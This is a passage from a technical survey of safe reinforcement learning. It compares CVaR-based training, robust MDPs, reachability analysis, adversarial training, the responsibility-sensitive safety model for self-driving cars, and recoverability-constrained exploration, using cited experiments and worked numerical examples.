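Here Zₜ is the cost at step t and ρ is the measure for a single step, such as CVaR. This makes decisions consistent, and in the example the car plans the long detour from the start. However, they acknowledge that the result is hard to interpret. With a tail of 10% at each of ten steps, the measure can put all its weight on a sequence of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A controller that makes twice as many decisions per second can become far more cautious with the same setting.

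### Training on the worst runs

Chow and colleagues developed a Lagrangian method for keeping CVaR below a limit. It uses the fact that

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / α }

where the best threshold ν is the VaR. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy many times and record the harm in each run.
2. Move ν towards the level that a share α of runs exceeds.
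3. Change the policy to improve its ordinary performance and to reduce the harm above ν, with a weight of λ/α on the second goal.
4. Adjust the multiplier λ as in the ordinary Lagrangian method, but with the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

The method converges to a locally optimal policy if ν adjusts fastest and λ slowest, under assumptions that include a finite number of states. Chow and colleagues tested it on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements, where it may be enough to consider the worst few per cent of outcomes. With a tail of one in a million, each run in the tail would get a million times the weight, which would bring back the noise caused by a huge accident penalty.

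Methods that maximise the CVaR of the return have a similar problem because they learn only from the worst runs. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping* that with a tail of 5%, these methods discard 95% of their data. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, used 20 runs per update and a tail of 10% or 20%, so the standard method learned from two or four runs at a time. If those runs all have the same return, the update is zero.

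The discarded runs also include the successful ones. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and prove that it can leave training stuck. A robot that finds a good route on a few runs learns nothing from them, because those runs aren't in the tail.

Mead and colleagues keep all the runs but cap their returns, so that the policy gains nothing from doing better than the cap. They prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the best policy, the capped problem has the same solution as the original one. In practice, the program has to estimate the cap as it learns. They tested the method in a maze where the short route led past a guard who sometimes imposed a large penalty. With capping, the policy learned the longer, safer route in all six training runs. With a more conventional CVaR method, it learned that route in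 two of six runs and failed to reach the goal in three.

Avoiding bad outcomes lowers average performance in these tests. In one task from Mead and colleagues, the agent crosses a road network with random delays. A stretch of main road takes 5.9 units of time on average and a country lane takes 7.3, but the main road can take 13 and the lane never takes more than 8. In their version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft gets a random bonus for landing on the right, with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. The worst fifth of those bonuses average about −70, so the policy that is best for CVaR lands on the left and gives up 70 points on average.

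Luo and Delage used a bonus that averaged zero, so landing on the left lost nothing on average. Their method adds a VaR term, which lets the program learn from all runs. Of the methods tested, only theirs produced policies that landed on the left nearly every time. These tasks show that an algorithm can learn to avoid a gamble that is common in training, but they involve no rare accidents.

### Learning the spread of returns

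Distributional reinforcement learning addresses the shortage of data in another way. It predicts many quantiles of the return after each action, such as the level that the return falls below 5% of the time, whereas an ordinary algorithm predicts the average. To learn the 5% quantile, the program penalises a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low, so the prediction settles where about 5% of returns lie below it.

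The program can then estimate the CVaR of each action by averaging its lowest quantiles, and it learns from every step of every run. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained driving policies with 32 quantiles. Averaging the lowest eight gives an estimate of the CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes.

But the lowest of 32 evenly spaced quantiles is at about 1.6%, so an outcome less likely than that hardly affects any of the predictions. The predictions may include a crash when it is a second away and its chance has risen to one in ten, but miss it ten seconds earlier, when the car could easily have slowed down. More quantiles help only if the program has enough data to learn them. Greenberg and colleagues also found that distributional methods have limitations similar to those of methods that learn from the worst runs.

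Most distributional methods reapply CVaR at each step. According to Mead and colleagues, this can make a policy too cautious or too optimistic over the whole run.

### Experiments in driving

Li and colleagues tested their policies at a simulated four-lane intersection without traffic lights. The reward was 50 points for reaching the destination and −50 for a collision, with smaller terms for smooth driving and distance from other cars. The policies controlled steering and acceleration ten times a second. The researchers trained each method three times and tested it in ordinary traffic and on left turns through denser traffic. A violation is a run that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule.

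| Policy | Violations, ordinary traffic | Speed, ordinary traffic | Violations, dense left turn | Speed, dense left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm | 21.1% | 8.5 m/s | 35.3% | 8.7 m/s |
| DSAC, an earlier distributional algorithm | 14.6% | 8.3 m/s | 21.6% | 7.7 m/s |
| New CVaR policy alone | 10.1% | 7.8 m/s | 15.5% | 7.5 m/s |
| New CVaR policy with a safety filter | 4.5% | 7.3 m/s | 7.9% | 6.7 m/s |

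Without the filter, the CVaR policy had less than half as many violations as SAC and reached its destination more often, but it drove 8% slower in ordinary traffic and 14% slower on the dense left turn. Some of the improvement came from using five prediction networks instead of one. A version of SAC with several networks but no CVaR had violations in 15.2% of runs in ordinary traffic, at almost the same speed as the CVaR policy.

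A 25% tail suited this task because standard policies failed in about a fifth of runs or more. When Li and colleagues varied the tail between 10% and 100%, smaller tails generally reduced violations, but when the tail was too small, the car treated normal traffic as dangerous and stopped moving. A tail below 1% is needed to tell policies A and B apart. A policy that violates a rule or hits something on one crossing in ten is also far from ready for a real road.

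*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) limits the CVaR of cost over the worst 50% of runs. On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method's average cost was below the limit on every task and was the lowest or tied for lowest on seven. The method also earned the highest return on several tasks.

On other tasks, the CVaR method did worse. When a simple robot had to reach a goal, its return was 11.0, against 15.0 for a Lagrangian method that controlled average cost and also met the limit. When the same robot had to drive in a circle, another such Lagrangian method had a return of 69.6 and a cost of 4.0, while the CVaR method had a return of 46.7 and a cost of 19.2. The main comparison reports average costs, so readers can't tell from it how bad the worst runs were. The CVaR method also adds noise when training its reward predictions, which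 accounts for some of its results. In a separate test that varied only the tail share, smaller tails lowered the average cost and left returns about the same.

Keswani and colleagues also trained policies in the MetaDrive driving simulator, where each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 1 and the cost limit was 0.1. Their method had the lowest cost, but no method met the limit. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

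A smaller tail wouldn't simply fix this, because in their theory the possible error in CVaR grows as the tail shrinks. If the typical error in the predicted quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR can be as large as δ/√α. That is 1.4δ for the worst 50%, 100δ for the worst 0.01%, and about 32,000δ for a tail of one in a billion. The actual error may be smaller, but a designer who wanted a guarantee would have to subtract this upper limit from the permitted cost.

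### The case for caution under uncertainty

Defenders of risk-sensitive objectives can reply that a developer doesn't need to list every hazard or write equations for how other drivers behave. The algorithm learns from samples, and where outcomes vary a lot, it favors actions whose bad outcomes are less severe. The intersection results support this, since the policies committed far fewer violations and were only slightly slower.

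CVaR also gives some protection against a wrong model. Majumdar and Pavone explain that any measure with the first four properties equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes each outcome at most 1/α times as likely as it is in the simulator. Suppose heavy rain affects 1% of simulated trips but 5% of trips in a real city, and the simulator is otherwise accurate. The average harm in that city can't exceed the simulated CVaR over the worst 20% of trips, but it can exceed a budget set on the simulated average.

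Developers can also find rare bad outcomes faster than they would by ordinary sampling. Greenberg and colleagues train on difficult conditions more often than those conditions would normally occur. This requires control over the sources of chance, which the developer of a simulator usually has. The method works for conditions included in the simulator, such as heavy rain. If the simulator gives a condition zero probability, as the Tartu simulator does with ice, CVaR gives it no weight for any α.

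## Worst-case guarantees and the assumptions they rest on

In worst-case methods, the engineer specifies a set of conditions the system may meet, such as all winds up to 15 m/s, and looks for a controller that can handle all of them. Unlike CVaR, these methods don't depend on how often a simulator produces each condition. Their strongest result is a worst-case guarantee, a proof that no violation occurs under any condition in the set. The proof doesn't cover conditions outside the set, so most disagreements about worst-case guarantees are about what the set should contain.

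### The robust Markov decision process

An ordinary MDP has one set of transition probabilities. A robust MDP has a whole collection of them, called the uncertainty set, and rates each policy by the member under which it does worst. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the task as

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

where 𝒫 is the uncertainty set and R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π if the world follows the probabilities P. It resembles a game with two moves. The engineer picks a policy, and then an opponent, conventionally called Nature, picks the probabilities that hurt that policy most.

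Uncertainty sets often come from data. Suppose a test car took a bend fast 100 times and slid three times. Taking the bend fast earns 10 points without a slide and −100 with one, and taking it slowly always earns 6. If the engineer trusts the estimate of 3%, driving fast is better, with an expected return of 6.7. But with only 100 passes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. At that rate, driving fast earns only 0.1 on average, so the robust policy takes the bend slowly.

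Grand-Clément's notes imply that if the set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the policy achieves its computed worst-case return with at least 95% confidence.

This is still a guarantee about an average, because the policy's score is its mean return over all runs in the worst model. Policy B from the earlier example has a fatal crash with a harm of 10,000 on one trip in a million. If the evidence shows only that the crash rate is between zero and five in a million, B's worst-case average harm is 0.05, five times that of policy A, so A scores better under the robust criterion. Better evidence about B's crash rate would close the gap, although B would be just as deadly as before.

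### Why the shape of the uncertainty set matters

Robust MDPs can be hard to solve. Even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. The difficulty comes from links between states. If the unknown quantity is tyre grip, one number affects every bend on the route, and a value that does damage at one bend may help at another. Finding the worst case means finding the single value that does the most damage over the whole drive.

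Most algorithms, including those in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), avoid this by assuming rectangularity, which lets Nature choose the probabilities in each state separately. In the simplest version, Nature also chooses separately for each action, and a method called robust value iteration finds the best policy:

1. Start with a guess of the value V(s) of every state.
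2. For each state and action, find the permitted probabilities that give the lowest expected reward plus discounted future value.
3. Set V(s) to the best of these worst cases.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

As a formula, each round computes

V(s) ← max over a of [ min over p of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

where p ranges over the permitted probabilities for that state and action.

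Letting the uncertain quantities vary separately in each state makes the worst case more pessimistic, because the road can then be slippery in one bend and grippy in the next, in whatever pattern lowers the return most. In an experiment in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the same policy had a worst-case return of 35.6 when the quantities were linked and 31.5 when they could vary separately. Optimising for separate variation raised the second figure to 38.7, but the paper warns that this may sacrifice performance under other plausible models.

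Rectangularity also limits how much a policy can learn from experience. Grand-Clément describes a problem in which one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but it isn't known in advance which is which. A policy with memory can try one action, observe the result and choose correctly from then on, while a policy without memory can't do better than choosing at random every time. Learning works here even under rectangularity, because the policy keeps returning to the same choice and Nature can't change the probabilities between visits. But the policy can't use what it learns in one state to predict what will happen in another. If a car brakes gently on a straight to measure its grip, and Nature sets the grip separately at every point on the road, the measurement can't be used to predict the grip at the next bend.

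### Reachability and the safe set

Reachability analysis classifies each state as safe or unsafe instead of relying on an average. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the safe set as the states from which, for every strategy the disturbance could follow, some control keeps the system out of the failure set. The disturbance may be wind, a slope or another vehicle.

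Many unsafe states look harmless. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s², but a downhill slope may reduce that by up to 1 m/s². At 20 m/s, it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to be sure of stopping. A car 38 m away would stop in time on level ground, after about 33 m, but it is outside the safe set because it would hit the obstacle on the steepest permitted slope.

Few systems have such a simple formula. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain a general method for working out the safe set:

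1. Write down how the state x changes under a control a and a disturbance b, each within stated limits: dx/dt = f(x, a, b).
2. Define a margin that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to an obstacle.
3. Work backwards in time. For each state, let the control push the margin up and the disturbance push it down, and record the lowest margin G(x) that the system reaches.
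4. Continue until the values stop changing. The safe set contains the states where G(x) is still positive.

If the engineer stops early, say after ten seconds of simulated time, the result covers only those ten seconds.

The same calculation also yields a controller. In each state, it picks the control a that maximises

min over b of ∇G(x) · f(x, a, b)

where ∇G(x) is the direction in which the margin rises fastest. In other words, it steers away from danger as well as the worst disturbance allows.

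In this game, the disturbance can react instantly to every control, which real wind doesn't do. Bansal and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that one of the possible winds will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, and the guarantee has to cover that wind too.

Reachability separates policies A and B without any choice of weights or tail shares. If the failure set contains only fatal crashes, and B can have one under permitted conditions, B fails the test however rarely those conditions occur. But this also means that an extremely implausible gust, if permitted, can shrink the safe set as much as one that occurs every week.

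### What the calculation costs

The standard method stores G(x) on a grid. With 100 grid points per state variable and four bytes per value, the requirements are:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 4 megabytes |
| 5 | 10 billion | 40 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |

Each additional variable multiplies memory and computation by 100. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. The number of states in a robust MDP on a grid grows in the same way.

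Describing two cars on an open surface takes five variables: their relative position (two numbers), their relative heading and both speeds. Each additional car adds four. By that count, the 63 nearby objects in the Tartu policy's input would bring the total to 253.

Researchers have found ways around this for some systems. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that split a system into smaller, overlapping parts and still get the exact answer. These methods worked for drone models with six and ten variables. Where an exact split isn't possible, an engineer can treat some variables as disturbances, which errs on the side of caution by making the safe set smaller than it needs to be. For traffic with many drones, one method ranks the vehicles, and each treats those above it as moving obstacles.

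DeepReach approximates G(x) with a neural network instead of a grid. It can handle many more variables, but it may give an unsafe state a positive margin, so its output doesn't prove safety unless it is separately verified.

### Training against an adversary

When nobody can compute the worst case, a developer can train a second network to look for bad cases. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots alongside an adversary that pushed them off balance and earned reward when they did badly. As the adversary found more damaging pushes, the robots learned to withstand them. On five tasks, including balancing a pole and walking, the resulting policies coped better with changes between training and test conditions than policies trained without an adversary. They also performed better when nothing pushed them.

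The objective looks like that of a robust MDP, but the worst disturbance the adversary finds replaces the minimum over all disturbances. If the adversary learns badly, the policy looks robust when it isn't. The adversary's strength is also hard to set. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that attacks of a fixed strength tend to be either so destructive that no policy could succeed or so weak that the policy learns nothing from them, and proposes adjusting the strength in every state.

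*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studied attackers that slightly falsify what a policy observes. The training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one policy often produced a weak one against another. Earlier studies typically tried 30 to 200 attackers per policy, so some policies may have passed only because nobody had found the right settings. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, which gives much better evidence but is still only a sample of the possible attackers.

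The game of Go shows what a sample can miss. The developers of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, trained it on positions from a known attack that involves cyclic groups of stones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary then beat one version trained this way in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. Although the training was meant to fix the weakness to cyclic attacks, another adversary used one to beat a later, stronger version in 56% of games.

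Adversarial training can therefore improve a policy, and a failed attack is some evidence that the policy is robust. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) makes the same distinction between empirical defences and certification, which provides provable bounds on performance. A proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of, as long as they lie within the stated set.

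### Why no car can be absolutely safe in traffic

Worst-case guarantees are hard to give in driving because the disturbances are other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. The paper then describes an ordinary motorway scene in which a car has other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If they all steer into it, it has nowhere to go, and no action it takes now can rule that out.

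If other drivers may do anything their cars are physically capable of, a car in the middle of traffic is outside the safe set, as reachability analysis defines it. Such positions are unavoidable on any motorway with more than two lanes, so a car held to this requirement would have to stay off the road.

Human drivers face the same problem, and the law expects reasonable care from them rather than absolute safety. Reasonable care includes allowing for some mistakes by others, but not for every conceivable one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye turned this idea into a mathematical model called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Its guarantee is that the car will never cause an accident, provided that others behave within stated limits, rather than that it will never be in one.

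RSS formalises five common-sense rules. A car should not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when another driver fails to give it. It should be careful where it can't see far. It must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

### The safe distance

In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane. The front car may brake suddenly, and the rear car needs some time to respond. In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating during that time. The smallest safe gap is then

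d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking that the rear car will at least apply afterwards, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

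Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.5 + 0.25 m before it brakes, by which time it has reached 26 m/s, and then needs 26² / 8 = 84.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25² / 16 = 39.1 m. The safe gap is

12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 m

The result depends strongly on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

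| Assumption | Safe gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 m | 2.3 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m | 2.6 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 97 m | 3.9 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 30 m | 1.2 |
| Rear car responds in 0.3 s | 50 m | 2.0 |

### The proof by induction

The formula covers a single emergency, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a rule for behaviour, the proper response, to show that the rear car never hits the front one, however long they drive. Once the gap falls below d, the rear car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it is stationary and the gap is too small, it must not set off.

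The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B and never reverses. It also needs a fact about a single emergency. Because the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the very beginning or when both cars have stopped. A gap of at least d is enough at both moments, so it is enough at every moment in between. The rest goes as follows:

1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, and it can't have run into anything before that.
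2. From any moment with a safe gap, either the gap stays safe for ever, in which case there is no collision, or at some point it shrinks to d.
3. In the second case, the rear car begins its proper response, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.
4. If the gap is safe again, the argument returns to step 2. If the car has stopped, it waits for a safe gap before it sets off, and the argument again returns to step 2.

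The drive is therefore a chain of such episodes, none of which contains a collision. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sees the main achievement as reducing a question about the future to one about the present. The car needs to check only one inequality with the current positions and speeds, instead of predicting what the front car will do for the next hour.

For roads with several lanes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in the same way. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways at once, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards a car in the next lane, it must stop drifting. If it was already behind the other car and has come too close, it must brake. They prove that if every car on such a road obeys these rules, none will collide.

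A car can apply the RSS rules to each neighbour separately and then follow the strictest limit. Computation grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, rather than exponentially as it does on a reachability grid. Treating neighbours separately works only because the definitions never require contradictory actions. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Such conflicts do occur at junctions and merging lanes, where RSS needs additional rules about priority.

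Under the fifth principle, when another driver breaks the rules, the car assumes that driver will carry on as before and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision without violating its duties to anyone else. If there is none, the car may still crash, though it would not be at fault under RSS.

### Too much caution

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* that worst-case assumptions about other drivers make the car drive too defensively or leave it with no permitted plan. They include RSS among the methods whose worst-case or static assumptions don't match how people drive.

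The example partly supports them. A gap of 58 m at 90 km/h is a little more than the two-second rule requires, and in dense traffic another car will move into it. The first car then has to drop back, and someone else may move in. If cars were 5 m long and all kept this distance, a lane could carry about 1,400 cars an hour. It could carry about 900 if every car had to allow for the one ahead stopping instantly.

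But much of the caution comes from assuming that the rear car brakes gently. Hasuo calls b the greatest *comfortable* braking rate, and if the car can brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency, the gap falls to 30 m. Hasuo also describes an extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which permits shorter gaps. So RSS doesn't have to be overly cautious, although shortening the gap gives up some of the reserve.

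Cosner and colleagues propose learning from real driving data how drivers share responsibility for avoiding collisions. Their model gives each driver a number that is positive for more than an equal share and negative for less. A merging driver, for instance, takes on more than the drivers already in the lane. They prove that nobody collides if the numbers add up to at least zero and every driver does the required share. This should produce more natural driving, but the guarantee relies on other people behaving as the data suggest. Training also enforces its constraints only through penalties, so the learned shares may not meet the theorem's conditions everywhere.

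### What the car fails to see

The RSS proof takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. If the car estimates that the vehicle ahead is moving at 25 m/s when its actual speed is 22 m/s, it will calculate a required gap of 58 m when it needs 67 m, and it may follow too closely without detecting the error.

An engineer can allow for small sensor errors by assuming the least favourable values. If the sensors may be wrong by up to 1 m in distance and 1 m/s in the front car's speed, a measured gap of about 62 m is enough. Hasuo cites work that extends RSS rules in this way. But no margin helps when the car doesn't detect an object at all. If a neural network mistakes a white lorry for the sky, for example, the car has no estimate of the lorry's distance or speed to adjust.

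Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately. They want at least two independent systems to detect every object, and they claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can then support a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The argument is roughly that if each system makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 30,000, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This holds only if the mistakes are independent, but heavy snow can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. The claim therefore needs evidence about joint failures, which are much rarer than single failures and harder to measure.

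### Assumptions set by convention

The 8 m/s² limit on the front car's braking is an assumption that can fail. Many cars can brake at about 10 m/s² on dry asphalt, and a car that hits a fallen tree may stop almost instantly. Hasuo gives the extreme example of a car struck by a comet, which the proof excludes because nobody would blame the driver behind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. A higher B makes the proof cover more situations but requires longer gaps, and they argue that regulators should choose the compromise. UN Regulation No. 157 sets a precedent by fixing a response time and a braking limit for the model driver used to decide which collisions count as preventable. Engineers also continue to adapt the parameters to new designs. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions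 that run outside the vehicle, where any network delay would add to the response time. At 25 m/s, every extra tenth of a second adds about 4 m to the gap in the example.

A broken assumption doesn't always mean a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps 58 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than the rule assumes. If the rear car brakes at only the required 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 28 km/h, but braking at 4.4 m/s² avoids the collision. Even if the front car stops instantly, braking at 7.5 m/s² is enough. The proof no longer applies in these cases, but b is set low enough that a car on a dry road can brake harder than the rule requires.

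On ice, that reserve disappears. If the rear car can't accelerate or brake at more than 1 m/s², and the front car has studded tyres and can brake at 2 m/s², the safe gap at 25 m/s is about 180 m. A car that keeps its dry-road parameters can crash even while satisfying its own inequality. The parameters therefore have to change with the weather, and the car needs information about how slippery the road is.

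Responsibility in RSS is also a convention. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that, under RSS, a driver can be held responsible for departing from the proper response even when the departure helped other people. This is a more serious problem for courts and insurers than for the proof. Passengers, though, care less about blame than about whether the car crashes, so RSS gives them a weaker guarantee than it gives the manufacturer.

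### Machine-checked proofs

The original RSS proofs were done by hand, and Hasuo warns that human errors are easy to imagine in complicated scenarios. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) rebuilt part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program that checks every logical step of proofs about software that controls continuous motion. They proved that the rules prevent collisions between two cars in one lane, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other.

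The core of the same-direction proof is that, at every moment of the drive, if the rear car braked at b and the front car at B, the rear car would stop behind the front car. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is the smallest possible, since with any shorter initial gap, some behaviour within the assumptions leads to a collision. Shortening the 58 m distance therefore requires different assumptions.

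This proof leaves out much of RSS. Sideways movement is harder because a car can drift left and then right without stopping in between, and Strauss and Mitsch leave it to future work. Their equations of motion also omit tyre friction. Each RSS rule applies to one type of scenario, and Hasuo expects that covering all of driving would take an enormous effort. The car has no guarantee in a situation that no rule covers. A proof about the rules also doesn't show that a neural network follows them, so Hasuo suggests a simple controller that takes over when the learned one is about to break a rule.

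The paper's printed formula for the safe distance omits the factor ρ² from its second term. When the response time ρ is below one second, the error makes the distance slightly too long, but with a longer response time it would make the distance too short. This may be only a typing error, but a proof covers only the formula given to the prover, and someone has to make sure that the car uses the same one. Strauss and Mitsch address part of this problem by translating the verified model into Python code, with a proof that the translation preserves safety. The prover can't establish whether real cars move as the model assumes.

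## Recoverability: being able to return to a safe condition

A car that drives at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it starts braking 24 m from a wall and can't steer away, it will hit the wall at 4 m/s. At 24 m the car is still undamaged, and a cost signal that records collisions is still zero. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* calls a state viable if some policy can keep the system out of failure for a given time with high probability. By that definition, the car at 24 m is in a safe state but not a viable one.

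A state is recoverable if the system can still return from it to a designated safe condition, such as a stop at the roadside or a landing. If a policy visits only recoverable states, the system can always return to a safe condition, which is close to the safe response to failure that regulators ask for.

### Unharmed, safe and recoverable

A limit at every step constrains only the current state, while the safe set contains the states from which the system can avoid harm forever. Recoverability also requires that the system can return to a specified safe condition. A planetary rover at the bottom of a steep crater may be in the safe set, since it can sit there undamaged for years, but it can't climb out. A system may also have a way back that isn't safe, if the only route leads through a hazard.

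*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a simulation on real Martian terrain to show why a rover needs to check both that a move is safe and that it has a way back. The method judges safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity with an error margin that widens far from the measurements. On an area of 120 by 70 metres, a rover that checked only for safety soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another rover checked only for a way back, but this ruled nothing out because in its model every place was reachable. The full method, which made both checks, explored more than 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach.

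### Why standard theory assumes a way back

Many RL algorithms explore by adding a reward bonus for rarely visited states. The proofs that these algorithms learn efficiently assume an ergodic environment, where some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) says informally that any mistake in such an environment can be forgiven eventually.

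Ergodicity means that every state can eventually be reached from every other state. This is true of a video game with a restart button, but a helicopter that has crashed can't take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel object that ergodicity, usually presented as a harmless technical assumption, rarely holds in practice. Without it, the efficiency guarantees of exploration methods fail too. For example, if an exploration bonus leads a rover into a crater it can't leave, the rover learns nothing more.

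### The probability of return as a constraint

Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a requirement. Let s₀ be a home state and T the moment when the operator recalls the system, for instance because fuel is running low. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

P(the system gets back to s₀ when it explores until T and then follows the return policy) ≥ δ

Here δ is the required probability of success, so 1 is the strictest value. The probability covers both chance events and the operator's uncertainty about the environment. For a helicopter learning to fly, a δ of 0.98 means a 98% chance of landing safely when the operator ends the experiment.

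The definition looks roundabout, but three simpler ones fail:

- A list of forbidden states and actions isn't enough. Suppose each crossing of a loose slope has a 1% chance of sending the rover into a crater. After one crossing it is still safe with 99% probability, but after 100 crossings the figure is 37%. Whether the slope is acceptable depends on how often the policy uses it.
- It isn't enough that a way back exists. A valley may have two exits, one of which ends in sand that would trap the rover. If the map doesn't show which, the rover has only a 50% chance of choosing correctly.
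- An average model can mislead. Suppose the rover can climb a certain ledge either always or never, with equal odds. The average model gives every attempt a 50% chance, so ten attempts appear to succeed with 99.9% probability. In reality, if the first attempt fails, so will the other nine.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a program can check quickly. This condition deducts a margin from the probability of return for every uncertain move. The program first finds the best way to return from each state, then looks for the most informative exploration policy whose probability of return, after the deductions, is at least δ. The second step is a CMDP that constrains the probability of return instead of setting a cost budget.

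They tested the method on a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°, so going down was often irreversible. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy (uncertainty) of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
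| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so the safety requirement more than doubled what the rover learned. This is unusual, since safety constraints normally lower performance. Among the constrained rovers, a stricter limit did reduce learning, and the rover permitted a 30% chance of being lost learned nearly five times as much as the one permitted 2%. A limit of 0% was impossible to meet. A rover that used the average model did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with a nominal limit of 2%.

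The probability of return also sensibly ranks policy A above policy B. A scraped car can still drive home, so policy A always returns despite its frequent scrapes, while policy B fails to return once in a million trips. But both policies easily meet a limit of 98%, and a regulator would have to set δ extremely close to 1 to reject B.

### When safety during learning matters

A simulator can be restarted, which makes any simulated environment ergodic, and its crashes harm nobody. Avoiding crashes during training could even be counterproductive, because a policy that has never come close to one hasn't practised recovering from that situation. The 24-metre problem remains after training, though, because the trained policy still has to brake in time on a real road.

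Safety during learning matters again when a developer continues training on real hardware, perhaps because the simulator's brakes or tyres don't quite match the vehicle's. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice with a model helicopter lifts it just off the ground and stays low enough to land safely by switching off the engine. A driver who wants to practise on snow first goes slowly to a wide open space. Both choose a place where nearly every mistake is recoverable. A test track serves this purpose for a car, while a full-size aeroplane needs height to give the pilot time to correct an error.

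### Learning when to retreat

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train robots with two policies. The task policy pursues only the reward, and the recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. Training works as follows:

1. Collect examples of violations before the task policy starts to learn, for instance by steering the robot towards obstacles under human supervision.
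2. Train a network to estimate the risk Q(s, a) that a violation will follow action a in state s, and train the recovery policy to choose actions with low risk.
3. At each step, let the task policy propose an action. If its estimated risk is above a threshold, carry out the recovery policy's action instead.
4. Record the result as if the robot had carried out the proposed action, so that the task policy learns what its proposals lead to.
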